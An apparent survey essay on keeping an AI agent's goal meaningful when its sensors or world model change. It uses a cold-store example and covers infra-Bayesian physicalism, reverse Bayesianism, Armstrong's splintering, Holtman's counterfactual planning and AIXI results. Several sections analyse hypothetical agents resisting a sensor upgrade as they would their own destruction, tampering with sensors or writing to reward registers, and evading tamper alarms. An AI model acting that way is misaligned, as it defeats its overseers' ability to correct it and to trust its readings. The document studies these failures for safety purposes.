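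Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own program *G* applied to each possible history. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to the use of sets of probability distributions, which let the agent leave some matters completely open, such as what *G* will output. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

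Suppose the store will be in the band at noon with probability 0.8 if *G* responds to some history by running the compressor, and 0.1 if *G* responds by switching it off. If the hypothesis includes no other physical difference between the two cases, the distributions overlap by 0.3, so the bridge transform gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the world runs *G* on that history. If the compressor also leaves a reliable trace, such as a higher electricity meter reading, the distributions don't overlap and the agent can be certain.

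Utility depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. (Kosoy and Appel use a loss function, which is utility with its sign reversed.) A "selfish" agent, which cares only about its own observations, gets the score of the history on which *G* runs. If that history stops early, the agent gets the score of its worst possible continuation. If *G* runs on several histories because the agent has several copies, the agent gets the best of their scores.

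These rules give definite scores for the cold store, but the owner would not like them. If the sensor is stuck at 1, *G* runs on a history of perfect readings, so the selfish agent gets a perfect score. It also gets a perfect score if its own sensor works but a standby controller runs *G* on readings from a jammed one. Now suppose the sensor sends six readings of 1 and one of 0, then nothing for the last three of ten steps. If the controller just waits for a reading, *G* never runs on a longer history. The worst continuation is three more 0s, so the score is six out of ten rather than six out of seven.

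Adding a sensor can cause a worse problem. *G* takes histories over a fixed set of observations, so if that set has no spare symbols, the engineers have to replace *G* with a program that accepts pairs of observations. Under a literal reading of the definition, *G* then stops running, so the selfish agent has as much reason to resist the installation as to resist its own destruction.

An agent can also care about programs other than *G*. Kosoy and Appel's diamond maximiser cares about programs that simulate a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and a similar agent could care about simulations of the air in the cold store. Such an agent's loss function does not depend on the set of observations, so the new program that accepts pairs can use it without translation. Kosoy and Appel consider this an advantage for passing human preferences to an AI with different senses. Adding,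 upgrading or losing a sensor changes what the agent can find out about the store, but not which simulations it cares about.

One of their constructions is less flexible. It lets the loss depend on hidden states, but counts a history only if every observation in it agrees with a fixed rule *E* from states to observations. If *E* describes the in-band sensor, *E* assigns no state a reading of 3, so no history with the thermometer's 3 counts. The designer has to either include the sensor's condition in the state, as in Xu and Hubinger's model, or use a version of the loss without an observation rule.

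The bird's-eye view also helps an agent reason about a lost sensor. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over a camera. A non-embedded agent can easily entertain the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black, because "all pixels black" is a simple event in terms of its observations. In physical terms, an exception for one covered camera would be extremely contrived, so a physicalist agent has good reason to expect food to keep spoiling in a warm store after the sensor stops reporting.

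Under the theory, an agent must never prefer that the world run fewer computations, a consequence Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The agent must therefore rank the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. A year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the formalism and reported little progress on its open problems.

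### Which event is the observation?

These models can represent a change of sensor, but a designer who wants an observation-based goal still has to decide which physical event counts as the observation. Suppose the in-band sensor lights a lamp, green when the store is in the band and red otherwise. A camera pointed at the lamp sends a high voltage along a wire for green and a low one for red. Software then writes 1 in memory for a high voltage and 0 for a low one. The designer could define a good observation as green light at the lens, a high voltage in the wire, or a 1 in memory. At first, all three occur exactly when the store is in the band. The table shows when each occurs after various changes.

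| Change | Green light at the lens | High voltage in the wire | 1 in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | In the band | In the band | In the band |
| New lamp is blue in the band, with a camera to match | Never | In the band | In the band |
| New camera sends a low voltage for green, with software to match | In the band | Out of the band | In the band |
| New software stores green as 2 and red as 1 | In the band | In the band | Out of the band |
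| Frost covers the lens, and the camera keeps sending its last green picture | Never | Always | Always |

Each of the three definitions fails after at least one harmless upgrade. With the new camera, an agent whose goal is about the wire would deliberately let the food get warm, while agents with the other two goals would keep it cold. The choice of definition also affects what an agent might tamper with. For example, Ring and Orseau's delusion box alters what reaches memory but not the light at the lens. Xu and Hubinger similarly distinguish an agent that values its observations, which might build itself a virtual reality, from one that values its internal states, which might put wires in its own brain.

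Watching the agent before the upgrade does not reveal which event its goal is about. Xu and Hubinger discuss a thermostat in which each observation corresponds to exactly one internal state. The thermostat's goal can be described equally simply in terms of observations or internal states, and the two descriptions imply different behavior only when someone changes the wiring.

A natural reply is to define an observation by its role instead of its location. Bensinger traces vision from the light on the retina through the nerves to the visual cortex, and says the important step is when the agent uses the resulting internal fact to decide what kind of universe it is in. On this view, an observation is whatever the agent updates its beliefs on. *G*'s input plays much the same part in Kosoy and Appel's theory, and the toy agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has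 a memory tape that records its observations. This definition still applies when an engineer moves the data to a new register. But it covers more than the owner intended, since Bensinger includes facts such as how much memory the agent is using. It also doesn't determine how to score the data. After the software upgrade in the table, the agent updates on a 2 where it used to update on a 1, and the old utility function still counts the 2 as a failure.

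An engineer can protect whichever event the owner picks by putting a converter in front of it, as the software does for the new camera, but she has to decide which new signals should count as the old 1. This is easy for the lamp. No converter exactly reproduces the old signal for the thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree, and at least three converters are reasonable for the pair of sensors. An agent with an accurate model of both sensors, the wiring and its own memory could predict what each converter would output in every state of the store, but to choose between them it would also need to know why the owner wanted the 1s.

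## Extending a utility function to observations it was not written for, 2013 to 2021

When the owner of the cold store mounts a second sensor by the door, her agent can observe a larger set of things, and the old utility function covers only part of that set. Economists had already studied a similar gap in work unrelated to sensors. People sometimes discover possibilities they had never thought of, but in standard decision theory, learning can only rule possibilities out.

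### What growing awareness leaves fixed

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) worked out how discovering a previously unimagined possibility might change someone's beliefs and preferences. One of their examples is Columbus, who could have listed drowning, turning back and reaching India as outcomes of his voyage, but not finding a new continent.

They define a state of the world by the consequence each available act would have. Suppose the store's agent can run the compressor or leave it off, and the only consequences are readings of 0 and 1. There are then four states. If it turns out that the sensor can also send a 2, there are nine.

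The agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and two conditions link its preferences. It must rank gambles among the old consequences as it did before. And if two acts have the same consequences as each other in every new state, it must rank them by what they do in the old states, again as it did before. Karni and Vierø prove that the new utility function then gives the old consequences their old values, apart from the choice of scale, and that the old states keep their relative probabilities:

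π(*s*) / π(*s*′) = π\*(*s*) / π\*(*s*′)

Here π and π\* are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and *s* and *s*′ are any two old states it thought possible. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes some states and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion. "Reverse Bayesianism" gives some of the probability to the new states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion.

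To see what this leaves free, suppose the agent gave these probabilities to the four old states:

| Reading if it runs the compressor | Reading if it leaves it off | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The new states now have a total probability of 0.2. Suppose all of it belongs to the state in which running the compressor gives a 2 and leaving it off gives a 0. Running the compressor is then worth 0.64 + 0.2 · *u*(2), and leaving it off is worth 0.2, so the agent should run it unless *u*(2) is below −2.2. The theory doesn't determine *u*(2) or the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply, about the probabilities, that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't prescribe anyone's starting probabilities either. That is a fair answer for people, who can consult their own preferences about a new disease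 or continent once they know of it, but a machine with a utility function on readings has no preference about a 2 until a designer supplies one.

The theory also preserves outdated utilities. After the thermometer replaces the in-band sensor, readings of 0 and 1 mean 0 °C and 1 °C, both too cold, but the agent must still value a 1 above a 0. The owner can outweigh this preference without removing it. If she keeps *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 and gives readings of 2, 3 and 4 a utility of 2, the agent will normally hold the store at 3 °C. But it will choose a certain 1 °C over a 40% chance of 3 °C with 0 °C otherwise. If the good readings had a utility of 100, it would take the gamble whenever the chance of 3 °C exceeded 1%.

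A second sensor by the door is harder to fit in, because it splits the old consequences into more detailed ones. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, points out that Karni and Vierø let the list of consequences grow but keep its level of detail fixed, whereas his own theory lets both change. In his theory, each outcome the agent can conceive is a set of more detailed outcomes, and only outcomes that stay the same when awareness changes keep their utilities, up to a change of zero and unit. Before the door sensor is added, "the middle reads 1" covers the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 0). Afterwards these pairs are separate outcomes, and neither "the middle reads 1" nor "the middle reads 0" is still an outcome. Dietrich's rule therefore places no constraint on the utilities of the pairs, and does not even require (1, 1) to be better than (0, 0).

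Karni and Vierø use ordinary updating when possibilities are lost. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory so that discovering new consequences can also rule out old states, which is closer to what happens when a technician replaces one instrument with another. But if the new instrument uses none of the old symbols, the theory has no old ratios to preserve.

### When a new possibility is itself evidence

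Some philosophers adopted the rule about probabilities, but Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their cases, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for you. "Affair" should now become less probable relative to "warm friends", although you had both hypotheses in mind from the start.

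The same thing can happen when a new distinction splits old possibilities. Suppose the cold store's agent considers a failing compressor and an open door equally likely explanations for a few readings of 0 each morning. When the door sensor is added, the agent realises that one part of the store can be warmer than another. Brief spells of 0 are consistent with warm air drifting in from the door, so the open door should become the more likely explanation even before the new sensor sends anything, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the two equally likely.

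One could defend reverse Bayesianism by dividing the change into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of the new possibility without changing the odds among the old ones, and then updates. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the steps to prompt an update. They also consider a weaker rule, under which the agent's new probabilities, given that one of the old possibilities is true, should equal its old ones. When a new distinction merely splits the old possibilities, one of them is still certain to be true, so the weaker rule leaves every old probability unchanged and fails in the same cases. They accept reverse Bayesianism where the discovery has no bearing on the hypotheses being compared. Roussos (2024) later argued in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that stating a rule for extending beliefs to a new set of possibilities first requires a theory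 of how the set changes.

Other philosophers propose that the agent allow for surprises in advance by including a catch-all hypothesis meaning "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make much sense of a possibility whose content it cannot describe. A designer who adds a catch-all symbol must also give it a utility. Suppose the agent averages a utility of 0.9 per reading and the owner reserves a symbol for "any reading I did not foresee". If she gives the symbol a utility of 0, the agent has a reason to keep unfamiliar instruments out of the store, and if she gives it 1, the agent has a reason to look for them.

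### Armstrong's refinements

In 2020, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looked for a way to carry an agent's goal from one of its imperfect models to the next without first describing a perfect one. He noted that AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics by shifting weight between programs, as it does after every observation, so nothing in the algorithm marks this shift as unusual.

In his formalism a model is a triple

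M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features, such as the pressure in a room or a past observation. E is the set of environments in which the model is meant to hold, each described by the values of its features. Q gives the probability of some facts about the environment given others. A feature can have several values at once or none (white light has many frequencies and no height), so the model can represent a sensor that sends nothing.

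A refinement of M is a model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} that covers everything M covered and is better in some way, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map *q* takes environments from E\*₀, a part of E\*, to environments in E, and every environment in E has at least one counterpart in E\*₀. For example, the ideal gas law does not distinguish between gases, while the van der Waals equation adds a feature for the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules occupies. Here *q* drops that feature, so a litre of oxygen and a litre of nitrogen under the same conditions correspond to one environment in the old model. De Blanc's matrix φ served a similar purpose, but *q* maps each environment in E\*₀ to exactly one environment in E and may leave some environments in E\* without a counterpart.

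Now let R be a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R\* on the new features such that

R\*(*e*) = R(*q*(*e*)) for every *e* in E\*₀

So R\* has to agree with R wherever the new model overlaps with the old one. Elsewhere it can take any value.

Armstrong illustrates this with an example from Yudkowsky, in which a factory handles "rubes" and "bleggs". Rubes are red, smooth cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are blue, furry eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. The first model has only two features, colour and texture, and R counts red objects. A refined model adds shape and glow. Counting red objects, smooth objects, cubes, or objects that stay dark are all refactorings in the refined model. Any weighted sum of the four counts also works if the weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's examples is the number of cubes, plus half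 the number of smooth objects, plus half the number of dark objects, minus the number of red objects.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Armstrong's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry, dark red cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smooth, dark blue cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If every object is an ordinary rube or blegg, the choice makes no difference, because the added features stay perfectly correlated with colour. An agent using the weighted sum can even lose its other detectors and still evaluate objects from colour alone. It infers that a red object is also smooth, dark and a cube, and gives it a value of 1, despite the negative weight on red.

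A single furry rube among a billion normal ones is enough to make the counts differ. That alone would make nearly every refinement ambiguous, since one can always invent a reward function that counts all red objects except one particular cube. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, roughly those that can be defined simply in terms of the new features. The refinement splinters R if several natural refactorings differ by more than some tolerance. He admits that "simply" and the tolerance are loosely defined, and that the choice of features affects what counts as simple. "Temperature" and "distance from the standard temperature", for example, carry nearly the same information but make different goals easy to state.

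Favoring simplicity can also lead to mistakes. One reader of Armstrong's post imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave those two alone, but a preference for natural refactorings discourages such exceptions.

### Does a new sensor splinter the goal?

For the cold store, the answer depends on how much *q* covers. If *q* takes any pair of readings and drops the one from the door, every pair has an old counterpart. The only possible refactoring then scores the middle sensor and ignores the door, so there is no ambiguity to detect. If *q* covers only the pairs that the well-mixed store has produced so far, (1, 1) and (0, 0), the three scoring rules from the background section (middle sensor only, mean and minimum) are all simple refactorings, but they score (1, 0) differently. Armstrong's weighted sums require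 this narrower *q*, because they match the old count only on ordinary rubes and bleggs. An engineer who connects the new sensor with software that treats it as an optional extra has chosen the wider *q*, perhaps without noticing that this was a decision about the goal.

A related difficulty with the tolerance is that the agent's actions can change how much two rules differ. If the two sensors have disagreed in 2% of the store's readings so far, the middle-only rule and the mean differ by an average of 0.01. An agent that adopts the gentle cooling plan, which favors the middle of the store over the door, could raise the disagreement to 60% of readings and the average difference to 0.3. A measure of splintering therefore has to consider what the agent might do with each candidate goal.

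The order of changes matters too. Suppose the store's fan breaks before the door sensor arrives, so the air is no longer well mixed. The agent's model still contains one reading, and the natural extension of its goal is to keep scoring that reading. The natural extension is the same when the door sensor arrives, so neither step looks ambiguous. But an agent that compared its latest model directly with the original conditions would find that the two places had the same temperature then, so its goal might have been about either. Armstrong concludes that, in general, an agent should look for splintering from the model of its training environment, not from the last successful extension.

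That comparison needs information about the past. Armstrong describes an agent that learns to tell palladium from vanadium only after training. If all the training rubes contained palladium and many later ones contain vanadium, the agent can detect that conditions have changed since training, using a feature that neither it nor its supervisor had noticed. But somebody must find out what metal the training rubes contained, and a new scanner cannot show this if those rubes have left the factory. The cold store's owner likewise has no record of last year's temperatures by the door.

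### Doubling the features to detect tampering

Armstrong applies the same idea to an agent that might manipulate its own detectors. The agent models each rube or blegg with ten features, five for the object itself and five for what the agent's detectors report. During training the two sets match, so the agent may have learned to value either the objects or the signals. Once its model includes environments where the signals and the objects differ, the two versions of the reward give different values. The agent can treat this difference as a warning of possible wireheading and ask for guidance, or follow a built-in rule against wireheading.

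The cold store's agent would need two features, "the store is in the band" and "the reading is 1". A sensor stuck at 1, or a plan to jam the sensor, can make one true and the other false. So can the thermometer, because a store at 3 °C is in the band but now gives a reading of 3. The test therefore detects any divergence between reading and world, whether the cause is sabotage, a fault or an ordinary upgrade. This makes it more useful for a designer who expects to change the sensors, but less specific as a test for tampering.

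It works only if the agent's model assigns some probability to a divergence. An agent that is certain its sensor is accurate sees no difference between the two goals, just as extra features made no difference while every object was an ordinary rube or blegg. Two copies of each feature may also be too few, because in the earlier example of a camera pointed at an indicator lamp, the light at the lens, the voltage in the wire and the number in memory could each diverge from the others.

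Armstrong suggests that splintering is a good moment for the agent to request human feedback or become more conservative, for instance by maximising the lowest score that any candidate reward gives. Maximising the lowest score is sensible for the pair of sensors, because the minimum is always the lowest-scoring of the three rules and it protects the food in both places. With the thermometer, it leads to bad behaviour. If the agent controls the temperature perfectly, any constant temperature scores 0 on at least one of "in the band" and "reading is 1", so the agent keeps the temperature at 3 °C for half the day and 1 °C for the other half, which guarantees 0.5 on both. If it instead takes the lower score at each reading separately, every plan scores 0 and it has no reason to prefer one to another.

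Another of Armstrong's proposals rewards the agent for staying in environments that resemble its training, using a term equal to the logarithm of their old probability. This term heavily penalizes unfamiliar readings, which could give the agent a reason to resist the upgrade. Armstrong thinks the term is almost certainly too restrictive as it stands, and would let designers name features that may vary freely. The owner could name the format of the readings as one of these features if she anticipated the change before the technician came.

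### Holtman's rule: keep the reward on the readings

Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven, responded to Armstrong's post with advice for avoiding splintering altogether. He advised designers to define the reward using only symbols for the readings of physical sensors and the commands to physical actuators, and to keep those symbols in every later version of the model. The rest of the model can then change freely. Holtman says that many machine learning systems already follow this practice.

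The details are in Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, which distinguishes the world the agent acts in from the modelled world it plans in. A function *sr* extracts the sensor readings from a real state, and the designer must supply a matching function *srp* that extracts predicted readings from a modelled state. A model is acceptable if

*sr*(real state) ≈ *srp*(modelled state)

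with probability 1, both now and after any action the agent might take. The reward function looks at a modelled state only through *srp*. Everything else in the model can be almost a black box, which suits learned models that nobody knows how to interpret.

This rule gives good protection when only the model changes. De Blanc's agent had a definition of temperature that failed when its physics no longer included atoms. A goal that referred to a thermometer's readings would have avoided this problem, because the agent's quantum model would still have to predict those readings. The rule also covers actions that the agent has never tried. Holtman shows why this matters with a model that only stores the outcome of every past step in a table. The table fits the record perfectly but cannot predict what a different action would have done.

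The rule offers no such protection when someone changes the hardware. Once the thermometer is in place, *sr* returns 3 for a store at 3 °C, and a good model learns to predict it. Both sides of the criterion match, but the agent still holds the store at 1 °C because it is rewarded for readings of 1. When the door sensor arrives, keeping the old symbol amounts to choosing the middle-only rule. When the old sensor breaks, the reward still depends on whatever its register contains.

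Holtman acknowledges a weakness of the same kind. In his example, an agent is meant to make paperclips, and a sensor sends a count of them to the agent's input registers. He calls this agent an "input register value optimizer", because it can raise its reward by making paperclips, by altering the sensor, or by writing a larger number into the registers. Even a 1% chance of registering 10^10000 paperclips would give it a higher expected reward than any number of paperclips it could actually make.

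He proposes to cap the count that earns reward at, for instance, 5,000 per step, and to surround the sensor and the computer with burglar alarms. Let B be the most the agent could earn over its lifetime under the cap. A detected intrusion carries a penalty of 200B per step. Even a tampering plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection has an expected penalty of at least 2B, which is more than the agent could gain.

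These alarms are extra sensors that the designer planned for, but they make unplanned changes harder. An alarm that reacts to any object near the sensor will also react to a technician replacing that sensor, and the agent loses 200B while she works. Holtman warns that a very large penalty could lead the agent to endanger bystanders by building defences around the protected zones. The owner would at least need a way to suspend the penalty during maintenance.

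His paper also handles changed hardware better, by adding an input terminal through which people can replace the reward function while the agent runs. When the technician fits the thermometer, the owner can enter a new function that rewards readings of 2, 3 and 4. The agent plans in a modelled world where signals from the terminal do not affect its reward, so it gains nothing by blocking the new function, unlike the agents in the previous sections that would refuse a correction. It might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal, so Holtman suggests keeping scrap that is easier to get nearby. The terminal lets people manage a sensor change they know about, but it doesn't help with a sensor that sticks overnight, because nobody knows that a new function is needed.

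Holtman also disputed Armstrong's connection between splintering and unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat, although its set of features has not changed. In most learning systems, he noted, that set never changes. Armstrong replied that the remedies may be similar in both cases. The distinction matters in practice for sensors. The door sensor adds a feature, so an agent can notice that its model has grown. The thermometer uses numbers that were already in the alphabet, so an agent that checks for splintering only when it gains a feature will miss this case.

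### Preferences about events

Abram Demski proposed in 2020 that the problem starts with requiring a utility function to be defined on complete worlds. If the universe consists of quarks, an agent with such a function has to identify people, tables and cold food among the quarks before it can value them, and the function must be rewritten whenever physics improves. Demski preferred Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the store is in the band". An event can leave any amount of detail unspecified and need not be defined in terms of complete worlds.

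The utilities must satisfy one condition. For any events *E* and *A*,

*U*(*E*) · P(*E*) = *U*(*E* and *A*) · P(*E* and *A*) + *U*(*E* and not *A*) · P(*E* and not *A*)

So the utility of an event is the average utility of the more specific events it contains. This average already allows for details the agent hasn't considered.

This applies naturally to the second sensor. Let *E* be "the middle reads 1", with utility 1, and let *A* be "the door reads 1". Suppose the door reads 1 in 80% of the cases where the middle does. If *E* keeps its old utility, the utilities *x* of (1, 1) and *y* of (1, 0) must satisfy 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 1. This condition gives more guidance than Dietrich's rule, but it requires the extra assumption that *E* keeps its old utility, and it still allows many answers. An owner who never cared about the door can set both utilities to 1, while one who had assumed the door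 also read 1 can set *x* to 1.25 and *y* to 0.

The owner's choice matters once the agent changes its behaviour. Under the gentle plan, the middle always reads 1 but the door reads 1 only 40% of the time, so with *x* = 1.25 and *y* = 0 the plan is worth 0.5 per reading. The stronger plan keeps both places in the band 80% of the time and neither the rest of the time. If (0, 0) has utility 0, the stronger plan is worth 1 per reading. With *x* and *y* both 1, the gentle plan is worth 1 and the stronger plan 0.8.

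Demski's full proposal drops the fixed utility function. The agent can keep revising its expectations of utility as it thinks, as long as they don't let anyone easily find a series of bets that is sure to lose it money. A critical review of his post agreed that changing ontologies is a real problem, but found at best a hint of a solution in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The framework doesn't specify the language in which the agent describes events, or how observations should change the utilities of those events. A new sensor needs both, since somebody has to add "the door reads 1" to the language and connect it with events the agent already values.

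In the thermometer example, the agent's behavior after the upgrade depends on which events the owner considered at the start. The utility of "the reading is 1" is an average over cases where the store is in the band and cases where it is not. If she allowed a 1% chance that the sensor would send a 1 while the store was out of the band, and gave that event a utility of 0, the agent can correct itself. Once it learns that a 1 now always means 1 °C, only the out-of-band case remains, so a reading of 1 has a utility of 0. If she assumed that the sensor could never be wrong, the out-of-band case had probability zero, so the condition allowed it any utility. After the upgrade, that unconstrained value becomes the utility of a reading of 1.

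## What has been proved about universal agents and the end of observation, 2016 to 2025

The formal results only partly support the long-standing criticism that AIXI, the standard non-embedded agent, cannot reason about its own sensors because it is not part of its world. AIXI can learn a great deal about how its readings behave, but it cannot represent the channel that delivers them. Wyeth and Hutter began working on the question after Wyeth failed to find a solid proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent.

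### A sensor swap seen from inside

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output its percepts, and a program's behaviour can change over time. For example, a program might simulate the cold store and output in-band signals for 500 steps, then whole degrees after that, which is how a technician's visit would appear to the agent.

Suppose the new sensor uses the old two symbols with their meanings swapped, and that describing the swap makes a program 40 bits longer. The longer program then starts with 2⁻⁴⁰ times the weight of the program without a swap. The two make the same predictions until the visit, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. Afterwards, if the store is usually in the band, the longer program might give each reading of 0 a probability of 0.9, and the shorter one 0.1. Each 0 then multiplies the longer program's relative weight by nine, so after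 thirteen 0s in a row it has more weight than the shorter one.

This rests on a general theorem. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, a Bayesian predictor that gives the true environment some positive weight will converge on the right predictions, even if the future does not resemble the past. Its total error is at most proportional to the logarithm of one over that weight. For AIXI, this means that a swap raises the bound only once, by an amount proportional to the 40 bits, however long the agent lives. If the owner kept changing the instrument in no particular pattern, the bound would keep rising.

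The theorem covers only the actions the agent actually takes, and it is about prediction, not goals. An agent whose utility function rewards readings of 1 will still hold the store at 1 °C after the upgrade.

The framework's alphabet is fixed, so it excludes new symbols, such as those from an added door sensor. It also excludes treating the sensory channel as an object in the environment. A program can simulate a cable and print zeros once somebody cuts it, but whatever the program prints is AIXI's percept by definition. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which a reading reaches it by another route, and no use for the bridge hypotheses that an embedded agent needs.

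### Predicting actions and readings together

AIXI predicts its readings, but it plans its own outputs without predicting them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem this causes, using the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that also predicted its own actions could learn to expect the misbehaviour.

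Adding a separate model of an agent's policy does not change what the agent expects to observe. Wyeth and Hutter show this with a "dualistic mixture", which contains every pair of a policy and an environment and weights each pair by the product of the policy's weight and the environment's weight. When the agent observes its own action, it updates the weights on policies but not those on environments. The part of the mixture that predicts percepts is therefore AIXI's original mixture, up to a constant factor.

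Their more thorough variant, joint AIXI, applies the universal distribution to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so a single hypothesis has to explain both. Suppose the cold store's controller and sensor share a power supply. With a bad supply, the controller outputs "compressor off" with probability 0.9 and the sensor sends 0 with probability 0.9. With a good supply, both probabilities are 0.1. The agent initially assigns a 10% probability to a bad supply. After it outputs "off", joint prediction raises that to 50%, and the probability of a 0 becomes 0.5. The dualistic mixture doesn't treat the action as evidence about the supply, so its probability of a bad supply stays at 10% and its probability of a 0 is only 0.18.

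Joint prediction has an advantage here because the agent's own output carries information about its sensor. But joint AIXI also chooses its actions using the same probabilities, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory. It may therefore keep the compressor on merely because switching it off would be evidence of a problem with the power supply.

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn something that AIXI learns easily. In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter consider, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action, which is 0 or 1. They build on *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which considers sequences in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it. On some of these sequences, the universal distribution's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. If the odd bits are actions and the even bits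 are rewards, it follows that for some sequence of actions, the joint predictor's probability for the whole correct reward sequence converges to zero. AIXI's probability for that reward sequence never falls below a fixed positive number, because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses.

The proof assumes that an adversary picks an uncomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual convergence theorem does not apply to them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. The result shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, not that it would misbehave.

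Normalising the universal distribution restores part of the guarantee. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and normalisation divides each by their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for the right symbol and 0.1 for the wrong one become about 0.86 and 0.14. With this change, the joint predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. This includes environments in which a technician changes the sensor at some fixed step.

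Together, the two theorems also show what goes wrong in the copying environment. The normalised probability of the right reward tends to 1, so the weight on the wrong reward must become negligible relative to the weight on the right one. The probability that the original predictor keeps withholding from the right reward therefore goes to neither reward, as though no reward might come at all.

Wyeth and Hutter doubted that the repair would work in noisy environments but left the question open. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) has since proved the corresponding result for a more powerful predictor, with both deterministic and stochastic rules. The question remains open for the ordinary predictor.

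### Agents that fit inside their own hypotheses

That more powerful predictor uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program print 1 with probability greater than ½?" It can answer them even about programs that consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. If AIXI's hypotheses can all use such an oracle, they can describe an agent that plans with those same hypotheses, so the agent's actions no longer have to be treated as an adversary's.

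Wyeth and Hutter consider this reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle. However, the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself. They also discuss Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Its convergence results assume that the policies it considers include its actual one, and reflective oracles can supply a set of policies that meets this assumption. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence is useful as a theory because it assumes so little, although it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness.

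Meulemans and colleagues combine the two kinds of prediction in hypotheses they call "universes". Each universe assigns a probability to the next action given the history, and to the next percept given that history and action. Averaging over universes gives the agent a self-model and an environment model. Every new action or percept changes the weights on the universes, and so can change both models. When the agent plans, it keeps the environment model but replaces the self-model with a policy it is free to choose. The predictions converge if the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition that joint AIXI fails to meet. The alphabet is still fixed, as it is for AIXI.

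An agent that predicts its own actions may also distrust itself. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to swim to another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If it decides only its next action and predicts its later ones, it may stay on shore because it is not sure it would swim.

The cold store's agent would face this problem if it could install the thermometer itself but had to unplug the old sensor first. In the earlier example, it could keep the store in the band 90% of the time with the old sensor, 95% with the thermometer and 50% with neither. If a half-finished job would leave it with no sensor, it should start only if it is at least 89% sure it would finish. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices acts almost optimally. He later added a note that the proof is broken, and he doubts the theorem is true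 as it stands.

### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

Probability is missing in the copying environment because AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program may print ten readings and then compute forever without printing an eleventh. No algorithm can identify all the programs that do this, so a universal predictor has to include them.

The predictor therefore uses semimeasures in place of ordinary probability distributions. A semimeasure ν gives each finite sequence *x* a number ν(*x*), the probability that the readings begin with *x*. For every *x*,

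ν(*x*) ≥ sum over *a* of ν(*xa*)

where *a* ranges over the possible next symbols. In an ordinary distribution the two sides are equal. The difference between them is the semimeasure loss at *x*:

L(*x*) = ν(*x*) − sum over *a* of ν(*xa*)

Suppose the readings begin with 1, 1 with probability 0.5. They begin with 1, 1, 1 with probability 0.3, and with 1, 1, 0 with probability 0.15. The loss after 1, 1 is then 0.05. Once an agent has seen 1, 1, the next reading is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 goes to neither.

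### The loss as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's probability that it is about to die. In the formalism, a policy is a function that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the function has no input, so the agent never acts again.

They prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves just as it would in an environment with no loss and one extra percept, which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it appears. This "death percept" must lie outside the original alphabet. It resembles the roboticists' symbol for a missing reading, except that no ordinary reading can follow it.

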